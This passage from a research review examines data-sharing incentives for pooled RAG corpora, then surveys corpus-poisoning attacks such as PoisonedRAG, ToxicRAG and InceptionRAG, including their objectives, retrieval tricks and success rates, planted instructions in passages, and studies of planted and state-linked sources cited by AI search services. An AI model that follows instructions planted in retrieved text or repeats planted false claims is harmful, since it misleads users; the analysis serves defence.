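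One proposal is to tie the accuracy of the model each participant receives to how much data it contributes. A participant that contributes no more than it would have produced alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that, each extra item earns an improvement worth slightly more to the participant than the item costs, until the participant receives the full model. In equilibrium everyone contributes enough to receive it, so the coordinator never has to hand out a worse one. The coordinator can also commit some data itself to avoid the equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

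The proof assumes that all items are equally valuable and that nobody submits fakes. Neither assumption suits a document collection, where one passage may contain the only correct answer and a thousand others may add nothing. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, explain how a participant can cheat when access depends on quantity. It submits a large invented dataset, receives everyone else's real data, and discards its own fake data before training. Simple checks may not catch this, because the participant can collect a small real sample and generate the rest from it. With documents, it could use a language model to reword a few genuine pages. The others would then train on its fakes, even though it has no wish to mislead them.

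To encourage honest sharing, Chen and colleagues compare each submission with the others. Their participants all want to estimate the same average. The coordinator splits the data from a participant's peers into two parts, then returns the first intact and the second with noise added. The coordinator adds more noise the more the participant's own submission differs from the intact part. Collecting enough data and sharing it honestly is then a Nash equilibrium, and the combined cost of errors and data collection is at most twice the lowest possible.

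This approach needs other participants' data to compare against. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that when nobody else has collected any data, a participant can submit made-up data without losing payment. The only hospital with records of a rare disease would be in that position. Comparison also treats difference as a sign of cheating, which would penalise the two hospitals whose guidelines differ for good reasons.

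Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, reward agreement between participants' training updates, so they need neither correct answers nor a public test set. For example, two participants might each report whether a parameter should go up or down. They earn a point if they agree and lose one if their reports on two unrelated parameters match, so they cannot gain by giving the same report every time. A participant that reversed its reports damaged the model and still received the full reward under an older version of this method, but earned less than the honest participants under the new one. For reports with two options, Witt and colleagues prove that honest reporting earns the most as long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious. The method again assumes that there is one correct answer, and it evaluates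 training updates, so it would not identify which documents caused a bad update.

### Documents rewritten to rank higher

Some participants, like companies that try to influence AI search, care more about getting their own documents retrieved and cited than about the shared model. *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) studied this motive by having 84 students compete for bonus marks. Over ten rounds, each student saw the previous round's documents and rankings, then revised short documents to rank well for three queries on the same topic.

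The students tended to imitate recent winners, especially when they could not use AI writing tools. Even so, at least four of five judges considered more than 93% of the documents relevant, and a majority found keyword stuffing in fewer than one in ten. This suggests that competition for rank in a shared corpus may produce many similar documents, which can push other evidence out of the top-k even if each document is decent.

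Such a contest may never reach an equilibrium. In Nachimovsky and colleagues' theoretical model, a publisher divides its document among several queries, and the ranker scores the document highest for a query when a certain ideal fraction of it is about that query. An equilibrium always exists with a single query, but none exists with two publishers and three queries if the ideal fraction is above one half. A document can then be ideal for only one query at a time, and at least one publisher can always gain by shifting its document's emphasis.

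*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to AI answers, where publishers compete for citations and the answer changes as they rewrite their documents. The paper proves that the rewriting settles if the system uses every document and a document's credit falls linearly with its distance from the answer. The rewriting can go on forever with top-k retrieval, which most RAG systems use. In simulations with five publishers, answers became less relevant to the question as the documents gained more influence over them.

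A stable system isn't necessarily better for users, however. When Dekel and colleagues gave all the credit to the document closest to the answer, the publishers almost never reached a stable state, yet answers and citations were generally more relevant than under rules that divided the credit. But when answers came entirely from the documents, without the model's own knowledge, giving all the credit to one document produced the least relevant answers.

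Rewriting can also backfire. In tests reported in *SAGEO Arena* (2026), several strategies lowered a document's rank at retrieval, and one automated method lowered it by about 22 places. The benefits at the answer stage were marginal.

Testing documents on several wordings of a question could make it harder for participants to write documents just to rank highly. In the student contests that used a neural ranker, fewer than 9% of the winning documents won all three of their queries, compared with at least 65% under an older ranker based on features such as word counts. A document tuned to one wording would therefore often rank lower on another, although the same is true of documents written in good faith.

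### Paying for documents that answers use

Payment can also persuade owners to share, but a low offer may attract mainly those with lower-quality work. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models creators who decide whether a platform's AI may use their work. The AI competes with them for the audience, and the platform returns part of the AI's revenue to those who share. A creator shares only if the part returned exceeds a threshold, which initially equals the creator's fraction of the total quality on the platform.

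Three creators with qualities of 6, 3 and 1 have starting thresholds of 60%, 30% and 10%. A platform that returns 20% of the revenue attracts only the weakest, since the strongest has the most to lose from a better AI competitor. Everyone withholds if the platform returns nothing and shares if it returns everything. Each creator who shares lowers the others' thresholds a little, and thresholds are also lower when there are many creators, so a large platform may attract everyone with a modest offer.

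The platform then has to divide the money. Many proposals use the Shapley value, which is the value a contributor adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) presents a low-compute way to calculate a version of it for the documents behind an AI answer. *Compensation Design* (2026) reports that Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, has launched a scheme that aims to pay sources by their estimated Shapley value.

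The result depends heavily on what counts as value. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, compare three rules for paying news publishers. Suppose an answer uses two facts. Publishers A, B and C all reported one of them, with A first, and only D reported the other. The rules would divide the payment as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
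| Split each fact equally among its publishers | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Pay whoever published each fact first | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pay for being indispensable | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/4 |

Under the last rule, an incomplete answer is worth nothing, and the credit goes to the publisher whose arrival completes it. D completes the answer unless it arrives first, so it gets the credit in three quarters of the possible orders.

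None of the three rules depends on whether a claim is true, so D would receive the same payment if it had made its fact up. The indispensability rule would pay D the most, and an invented fact is more likely than a real one to have a single source. In a test with 1,974 search queries about the war between Iran and the United States, Mobius and colleagues found that an average of 22.4 publishers had carried each news fact cited in the answers. They warn that a publisher can become indispensable by publishing what nobody else will match, and they regard the indispensability rule as the least robust. They consider payment for invented stories a minor problem for news, because such stories make up a tiny part of what people read. It could be a bigger problem in a corpus that attracts contributors by paying for unique material.

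Paying the first publisher keeps copies from earning anything, but only if the system recognises them as copies. When Mobius and colleagues compared only the articles retrieved for each query, 86.2% of the cited facts and comments seemed to come from a single publisher. When they used an index of the full collection, only 27.2% did. A shared corpus that pays for originality would therefore need to compare each new document with the whole collection.

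### Scoring contributions on other participants' questions

The reward and the reputation score both fail because they value documents by the contributor's own questions. A coordinator could instead measure how much a contribution helps everyone else:

$$v_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[f_j(P_{\text{shared}})-f_j(P_{\text{shared}}\setminus P_i)\Big]$$

Here N is the number of participants, and f<sub>j</sub> is the accuracy of participant j's model on questions j kept out of training. Each participant tests the store with and without i's documents and reports only the two scores, so its questions stay private. Filler would score about zero and misleading passages would score below zero, without anyone having to label them. If the payment for v<sub>i</sub> exceeded c<sub>i</sub>, participant i would gain by contributing useful documents. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated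 Learning Agents* (2025) takes a related approach. It attributes free riding to schemes that reward everyone according to the shared model's accuracy, and uses a separate scoring function instead.

This simple version undervalues documents that two participants both supply, because removing either copy changes nothing, so neither participant earns anything for them. The Shapley value would split the credit between them, but calculating it exactly for eight participants means evaluating 256 combinations of contributors. To include the effects on training, the coordinator would have to train a model for each combination.

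The method also needs questions with known answers, which are expensive to produce and were already scarce among CoRAG's participants. *Federated Inference* (2026) notes that systems that collaborate only at answer time usually have no correct answers to check against, and that substitutes such as the model's confidence or agreement between models are often unreliable. With 450 test questions per participant, as in CRAB, a one-point change in accuracy is only four or five questions. A test set of that size might reveal a large batch of poor documents, but rarely a single poor document.

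The participants doing the scoring may have their own motives. For example, a firm could falsely report that a rival's documents had lowered its accuracy. Honest scores can also conflict. Hospital B's guideline would lower hospital A's score and raise the scores of hospitals that follow the same practice as B. Averaging the scores would hide this conflict, so the coordinator would do better to keep them separate and let A exclude the guideline from its searches while the others keep it. A document planted to change the answer to one question would pass unless another participant happened to test that question.

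## How a planted document changes an answer

A hostile participant can change the answer to a question by adding a few passages to a shared corpus of millions. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that each passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the passage must rank in the top-k for the question, because the model that writes the answer receives only those k passages. Under the generation condition, the model must then use the passage's claim as its answer.

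### The attacker's objective

Suppose the attacker chooses m questions, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>m</sub>, and a false answer b<sub>i</sub> for each. Zou and colleagues describe the attack as a search for the set of passages, Γ, that makes the following average as large as possible once the attacker has added Γ to the corpus D:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\Big[\text{reader}\big(x_i,\;\text{top-}k(x_i;\,D\cup\Gamma)\big)=b_i\Big]$$

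The bracket counts as 1 if the reader gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The average is therefore the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the attack works. For a single passage z and a single question x, the two conditions are

$$z\in\text{top-}k(x;\,D\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{reader}(x,\{z\})=b$$

The second condition concerns the passage by itself, on the reasoning that a reader who gives the false answer from the passage alone is also more likely to give it when the passage appears among others.

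Corpus size affects only whether a planted passage is retrieved, and even that effect is small. To reach the top-k, the passage has to match the question better than the k-th best honest passage does. That threshold rises only when the corpus gains more good passages on the same question, so a million extra documents on other subjects don't change it. Zou and colleagues had a 97% success rate in a corpus of 2.7 million passages and 95% on the same questions in a corpus of 21 million, where the five passages planted for each question made up about one in 4.2 million.

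### Five passages per question

The 97% success rate comes from an experiment by Zou and colleagues that most later work builds on. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from Natural Questions and planted five passages for each. Their attacker knew the questions but could not see the corpus, the retriever or the reader. The reader was Google's PaLM 2, which answered 70% of the questions correctly before the attack. Seven other readers gave the attacker's answer 88% to 97% of the time. With PaLM 2, the success rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions need evidence from several documents, and 91% on MS-MARCO, a collection of web searches.

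Comparisons with simpler attacks show that both conditions are necessary. Passages that matched the question but made no claim filled all of the top five places and changed only 3% of the answers. Text tuned to steer the reader, but not to be retrieved, never reached the top five and succeeded 2% of the time. Plain false statements, not written to rank well, took about half the places on Natural Questions and still succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA they took nearly all the places and succeeded every time. A false document on the right subject can therefore do great damage without any engineering, so participants who are merely careless also pose a risk.

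The setup made the attack look more effective because the number of planted passages, five, matched k, the number of passages retrieved. Planted passages filled 96% of the retrieved places, so the reader model usually had almost no clean evidence to compare them with. When Zou and colleagues raised k above five, the retriever returned more clean passages and the attack's success rate fell.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what happens when honest evidence is more plentiful. They repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, then added more passages with the correct answers to the corpus:

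| Corpus | Share of the top five that was planted | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Natural Questions | 96% | 62% | 27% |
| Some correct passages added | 48% | 11% | 65% |
| Many correct passages added | 19% | 3% | 89% |

Even without an attack, the top five passages retrieved from the original corpus included only one correct passage for most questions. Adding a few more correct passages defeated most attacks, partly by displacing planted passages and partly by giving the reader evidence against those that remained. For a shared corpus, this suggests that questions answered by only one or two documents, such as those about a rare disease or a new product, are the most exposed. Adding correct passages is less useful as a defence, because the benchmark's additions closely matched the questions under attack, and an operator would not know which questions to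 reinforce.

### One passage, or one claim split between two

An attacker who can't fill the whole top-k needs passages that change the answer even when honest passages are retrieved too. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack designed to work with one passage per question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested it with five passages per question, as they did the other methods in their benchmark. With some correct passages added, the stronger of CorruptRAG's two versions took up less of the top five than PoisonedRAG (40% versus 48%) but succeeded on more of the questions (50% versus 11%). With many correct passages added, that version still succeeded on 20%. The two attacks had similar access to the reader, so the difference probably lies in how the passages present their claims.

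*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduce two more one-passage attacks. ToxicRAG's passage presents the false answer as a recent change to what people previously believed. This is hard for a RAG system to handle because operators add retrieval so that the model will follow real updates.

Lu and colleagues limited every method to one passage and tested four readers with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. Under this limit, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was only 30% to 46%, while ToxicRAG's was 86% to 91%. ToxicRAG also succeeded on 74% to 80% of HotpotQA questions and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO questions. Its passages ranked first less often than PoisonedRAG's, so its higher success rate came from the second condition.

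These figures come from a setting that was unusually easy for the attacker. The Natural Questions index held 100 planted passages and only 115 to 127 clean ones, so nearly half of it was poisoned. The MS-MARCO index was more realistic, with 9,139 clean passages. A planted passage reached the top five for only 66% of its questions, but the attack still succeeded on more than 60% of them, so the reader models gave the false answer almost every time a planted passage was retrieved.

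The comparison between one-passage attacks is also unreliable. ToxicRAG beat Chang and colleagues' method 88% to 83% on Natural Questions with Llama 3 as the reader. Lu and colleagues later tested ToxicRAG with the same stated settings, and it scored 71%. The evidence that one passage can be enough to change an answer is fairly good, but it doesn't show which of these methods is strongest.

An attacker can also spread a false claim across several passages. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the claim between two passages that each look harmless, so the false answer follows only when the reader combines them. The generation condition therefore has to apply to sets of passages, since only the pair meets it. A reviewer who checks documents one at a time could approve both, and the attack also got past several automatic filters that work passage by passage.

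*InceptionRAG* used corpora of millions of passages and retrieved ten for each question (k = 10), so legitimate passages outnumbered the two planted ones by four to one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash generating the answers, the attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions items, 90% of HotpotQA items and 83% of MS-MARCO items. PoisonedRAG, also with two planted passages, succeeded on 32%, 76% and 51%, respectively.

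However, the attacker in these tests could try up to 25 versions of the passages on the live system for each question and keep one that worked. When the attacker used one fixed wording for all questions, the rates with Gemini fell to 50%, 65% and 22%. The passages also carried extra phrases urging the reader to trust them, which a careful reviewer might notice. Without those phrases, the split claim still succeeded on 40% to 66% of the questions.

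Larger reader models were generally more susceptible to the split claim. The small Llama 2 model gave the false answer on 46% of the Natural Questions items, about half Gemini's rate, probably because it often failed to connect the two passages. The trend was weaker among more capable models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the false answer on 80% of the items, and the much newer Grok 4 Fast did so on 84%.

### What makes a planted passage retrievable

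In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the retrieval condition separately. They used 623 questions from two small scientific and medical collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, and varied the text and number of the planted passages and how much of the question the attacker knew. They checked whether planted passages reached the top ten results, but not how a reader model used them.

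Matching the question's wording mattered most by far. When the attacker knew the whole question, a retriever that combined word matching with a simple vector method ranked a single planted passage in the top ten for every SciFact question and 89% of NFCorpus questions. Planting five passages instead of one barely changed these rates, but it pushed out more legitimate evidence. The share of SciFact questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% before the attack to 65% with one planted passage and 55% with five.

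Adding an instruction to the passages had little effect on whether they reached the top ten results. With BGE-small, a neural retriever, five passages that matched the question reached the top ten for every question in SciFact and NFCorpus. With the instruction added, they still did so for every SciFact question and 99% of NFCorpus questions. A retriever ranks text by relevance, so it does not protect against a relevant passage that also contains an instruction.

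The attacker doesn't need the full question. For 162 longer SciFact questions, Sung and colleagues planted five passages using only some of the question's key words, chosen at random:

| Key words known | Average share of the question's key words | Planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 20% | 39.5% |
| Four | 40% | 89.5% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Many people searching for the same thing use some of the same words, so a participant who knows the subject can often guess enough of them. Guessing is easier when questions are short. In NFCorpus, two key words covered the whole question more than half the time.

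Planted passages can also affect questions they were not meant for. When Sung and colleagues targeted every NFCorpus question at once, planted passages made up 31% of the corpus. On average, 7.2 of one retriever's top ten results were planted passages, although only five had been written for each question. Few real corpora would be that contaminated, but in a corpus devoted to one subject, a passage aimed at one participant's question could displace evidence that another participant needs.

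### False evidence, instructions and refusals

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planted passages that offer false evidence from those that contain an instruction, which the model may follow as if it came from the user. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, a simple instruction made GPT-4o-mini give the attacker's answer for 94% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG's false evidence. Instructions succeeded less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (65%), but it was no better than GPT-4o at resisting false evidence.

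The attacker may also want the model to refuse to answer. A manufacturer, for instance, might prefer no answer to an accurate one about a product recall. The objective stays the same, with a refusal replacing the false answer. Three refusal attacks succeeded on 59% to 87% of the Natural Questions items, but on no more than 5% once the corpus contained some extra correct passages. With those passages present, the attacks mostly failed at retrieval, and planted passages made up only 6% to 25% of the top five.

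Other attacks try to make the model refuse every question that contains a chosen word or phrase, such as a company's name. Their success varied widely. On Natural Questions, one called AgentPoison succeeded 99% of the time, another 35% and a third never. AgentPoison assumed that the attacker knew the contents of the corpus and had a copy of the retriever. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the attack met only the first condition. Its passages filled the top five results, but the reader still answered every question correctly.

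### One question or a whole topic

An attack on a chosen word has a wider scope than one on a fixed list of questions, because the attacker doesn't know in advance what people will ask. The objective becomes an average over future questions:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{1}\Big[\text{reader}\big(x,\;\text{top-}k(x;\,D\cup\Gamma)\big)\in B\Big]$$

Here π is the range of questions people are likely to ask about the topic, and B is the set of answers that suit the attacker, such as refusals or recommendations of its product. The attacker must estimate π and plant passages that rank well for many wordings at once. Tran and colleagues note that one method plants a small shared set of passages for groups of similar questions, and that its success depends on how well the sampled questions represent the real ones.

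A topic-wide attack may aim to shift opinion instead of changing a fact. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one that pushes answers across a topic towards a chosen side. Xu and colleagues report that it scored 0.49 with a Qwen model and 0.48 with a Llama model on a collection of debate questions. These scores measure the shift across many answers, not the share of questions on which the attack worked. A firm or campaign group could use this kind of attack to make every answer on a subject lean its way. The attack is hard to spot in any single answer, since each may be a defensible opinion.

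Few defence papers address this wider scope. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of 64 attack papers as aimed at it, but only 2 of 56 defence papers. Six of those 31 attack papers are about extracting private text from a corpus without knowing beforehand what it holds, and both defence papers are about protecting private text. Without these, their count leaves 25 attack papers on changing or blocking answers, and no defence paper aimed mainly at an attacker who wants to influence a topic without knowing the questions.

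### Several attackers and one question

If one participant has a reason to plant a false answer, others may have reasons to plant different ones. In *PoisonArena*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven published attack methods, alone and in competition, on 100 items from Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each round of competition, two or more methods attacked the same question, each promoting a different wrong answer. The answers were meant to be about equally plausible, and no attacker knew what the others had planted.

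| Method | Success alone | Success in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 84% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% |
| GARAG | 7% | 1% |

Most of the losses began at retrieval. When PoisonedRAG had no access to the retriever, its score for getting passages into the top-k fell from 0.97 alone to 0.10 against rival attacks. GASLITE's score stayed close to 1. It tunes its passages using the retriever's parameters, so they outrank rival passages as well as honest text.

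Chen, Yang and colleagues also estimated a strength θ for each method with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their contests. In this model, the probability that method i beats method j is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

The estimates are 1.69 for GASLITE, −0.14 for AdvDecoding and −0.23 for PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever. GASLITE would therefore beat that version of PoisonedRAG about 87% of the time. AdvDecoding would beat it about 52% of the time, even though AdvDecoding's success rate alone was 25 points lower.

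Competition between attackers can lower each one's success rate without restoring the correct answer. If three firms each plant a different false answer and the model repeats one of them, the user still gets a false answer. Competition also doesn't weaken an attacker who plants the same claim under several names, because those passages support one another.

### From the laboratory to a shared corpus

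Almost all of these experiments assume that the attacker's passages get into the corpus. That is a large assumption on the open web, but a pooled store is designed to let any participant add documents. A federation that merges results by rank can make the attack even easier, because it may include each owner's best matches however poorly they fit the question. A hostile owner would then get passages retrieved for every question without having to outrank the other owners' passages.

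Some of the strongest attacks assume access to the retriever, which an outside attacker may not have but every CoRAG participant does. The passage vectors also stay fixed during training, so a passage that an attacker tunes in the first round keeps its vector through the last round. For joint training, the realistic tests are therefore those in which the attacker can inspect the retriever.

Knowing the question is a bigger advantage, because participants keep their questions private. Not knowing the exact wording lowers the attacker's success rate, though less than one might hope. When Zou and colleagues reworded each Natural Questions item after planting the passages, the success rate fell from 97% to 87%. When the reader was an agent that wrote its own searches, the rate fell to 72% on Natural Questions and 52% on MS-MARCO. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also found lower success in conversations,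 where the system rewrites each question using the earlier turns. By contrast, both of *InceptionRAG*'s passages reached the top ten for at least 99.8% of reworded questions. The attacker still has to know the question's subject in advance.

Newer readers do better than PaLM 2 but remain vulnerable. With ten models released up to early 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 54% to 76%. All ten are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these rates may not apply to current systems. The closest newer evidence is a test by Ahmed and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 abandoned most of its correct medical answers after seeing an outdated document that had not been optimized to mislead. Better reasoning can help a reader weigh conflicting passages, but it can't supply reliable evidence that is missing from the top-k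 passages.

None of the experiments described here trained a model on the planted passages. In CoRAG, training might offer some protection, because a passage that supports a false answer would get a low target weight, and the retriever would learn to rank it lower for questions like those in the training data. The protection would be weaker for questions that no participant has labelled. A hostile participant could also reverse the effect by labelling the false answer as correct in its own private training data. The retriever would then learn to rank the planted passage higher, and averaging would pass part of that change on to everyone else.

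## Planted and partisan documents on the open web

The web is the largest shared corpus, and almost anyone can add to it. Researchers can therefore plant documents there and test how they affect the AI search services people use, instead of testing on a laboratory copy of Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues did this in spring 2026 with posts about things that don't exist.

### Ten invented topics

Liu and colleagues published posts about ten harmless topics, such as a toy, a soymilk shop and a photography project. They put one post per topic on each of YouTube, the Chinese portal Sohu and the Chinese programmers' site CSDN. Each topic came with a few made-up details, mostly statistics, that an AI service could only have picked up from the posts. The researchers then asked ten services three questions about each topic every day for a week, which produced 210 answers per topic and 2,100 in total.

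| Topic | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating an invented detail | Services citing a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 56.2% | 8 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 |
| Abstract concept | 36.2% | 34.8% | 6 |
| Bookstore | 36.2% | 31.9% | 5 |
| Soymilk shop | 35.2% | 30.5% | 5 |
| Theme park | 32.4% | 28.1% | 5 |
| TV show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 |
| Toy | 22.9% | 17.6% | 4 |
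| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 |
| Aroma storage box | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All topics | 32.4% | 28.8% | – |

The aroma storage box probably failed because of its name, which the services seem to have misread or rewritten. Liu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 30.4% to 34.4% for the overall citation rate. That calculation treats all 2,100 answers as independent, although each group of 210 depends on the same three posts. An interval based on the ten topic rates runs from about 21% to 44%, and the rate for a single new topic could easily fall outside it.

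The services also differed widely. DeepSeek cited none of the posts, while Perplexity, ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao cited posts on the most topics. Liu and colleagues report rates for individual services only for a smaller test, which covered an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers. They posted about each on nine sites, and counted a service's answers only from the first day on which it cited a post. The counts for the engineering concept were:

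| Service | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Doubao | 30 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Kimi | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wenxin | 16 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 2 of 33 |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DeepSeek, Qwen | never cited | – |

This way of counting inflates the scores of services that were slow to find the posts. Each service got five questions a day about the concept, so Yuanbao's perfect score probably comes from the last day alone. Over the full week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. Perplexity cited the posts 13 times without repeating any invented details, which shows that citation counts can overstate a document's influence.

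Liu and colleagues wrote the posts themselves, so we know the intent and where the details came from. Their tests provide less evidence about whether anyone would believe those details. They counted an answer that repeated an invented statistic with a warning the same as one that presented it as fact, and they didn't measure what users would have thought.

The invented topics also had no competing coverage. In the debate about junior programmers, which many people had already written about, only three services cited the posts. Once they began citing them, they did so in 18.8% of their answers and repeated a detail in 3.5%. Existing coverage may explain the lower rates, but the debate also differed from the engineering concept in subject and in the kind of question.

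### Where a document appears and how long it lasts

The site where a post appeared made a big difference. In answers to 120 questions asked in March 2026, the 20 most cited sites received between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of a service's citations. On average, ordinary users could publish on eight of a service's ten most cited sites. Some services also favoured their owners' sites. ByteDance's Doubao gave ByteDance sites 13.5 times the share of citations they received on the other services.

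In five matched comparisons about obscure travel destinations, the post on a frequently cited site always appeared first. On rarely cited sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week. Publishing more articles did help on Sohu, a site that the services already used. Twenty articles there earned 128 citations, compared with 24 for one article, although each batch was about a different topic.

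Chatbots can also keep citing documents that have been deleted. On day 11 of the smaller test, Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles and kept asking the same questions. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the engineering concept four days later, presumably from stored copies.

### State-linked sources in election answers

Observational studies cover real controversies, but they have to infer who published a document and why. The largest comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election of October 2026. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), a summary by an Estonian blog, gives more of the set-up. The researchers put 54 questions to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's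 AI summaries over ten weeks, in three languages, and counted answers that cited at least one source linked to a hostile state:

| Language of the question | Source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Source owned by a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The first column depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as influence. The most frequently cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that they assessed as following Kremlin narratives. Counting only state-owned sources halves the figure for Russian answers but raises its ratio to the Latvian figure from about nine to about thirteen. Russian answers cited hostile sources more often than Latvian answers did on 52 of the 54 questions.

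The rate also varied by service. Gemini cited such sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI summaries in 20% and OpenAI's search in 16.8%. All four can draw on roughly the same web, so the difference must come largely from how each company selects sources. The ranking doesn't seem stable. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), which tested five chatbots with only four questions, found Gemini the cleanest. Even within the ten-week Latvian study, Claude almost completely stopped citing two Russian state outlets shortly before the election.

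Answers that cited hostile sources were usually not false. Claude, for example, cited Russia's Central Election Commission for a description of Latvia's electoral system. Answers to questions with checkable facts were mostly accurate, but only 5.4% of those citing the most common state media identified them as state media. Accuracy is much harder to score on the question of whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, where up to 80% of answers cited hostile sources. The study did not measure whether the answers changed voters' minds.

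The results show little sign of a campaign aimed at the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no rise in exposure beforehand. Only 1% of the hostile citations were to the Pravda network, a group of Russia-linked sites that researchers suspect of publishing in bulk for AI systems to pick up. Openly Russian institutions, such as the foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik, were cited far more often. A parallel study of 13,476 answers about Sweden's election found hostile sources in 20.9% of answers in Russian, 0.1% of those in Swedish and under 1% of those in Arabic and Somali, so the problem doesn't affect minority languages in general.

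Other languages are affected too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about the invasion of Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. Questions biased in Russia's favour were more likely to produce such citations. Chatbots also often provide material from a particular outlet when a user asks for it. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes tests in which Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets and only Meta AI refused throughout. Those tests measured access on request, so they don't show how often ordinary questions lead to the same pages.

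### Questions that only partisan sites answer

A model is more likely to repeat a false claim when no reliable outlet has covered it. Search researchers call such a gap a data void. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index commissioned tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

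Among the answers that repeated one of the claims, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%. Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. Across all 128 answers, Mistral endorsed the claim about a third of the time and Claude about a fifth.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers were of four kinds, ranging from saying there was no evidence to flatly confirming the claim. A single query is therefore a poor test of whether a planted claim has affected a model's answers. Citations are also an incomplete record of the sources a model used, because Claude sometimes searched without listing any, and the researchers had to work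 out its sources from the text of its answers.

GDI chose topics where it already knew good coverage was missing, so the 70% figure doesn't estimate how often users see Russian claims. The study records whether the answer endorses the claim, which citation counts don't measure. It can't show whether the sites wrote their pages for AI systems, search engines or people.

*GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, makes a stronger claim about intent in its study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation linked to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. Of 3,000 answers from five models, 16.6% served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without saying that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate (Miller, *AI Manipulation*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), 52% refuted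 the claims outright.

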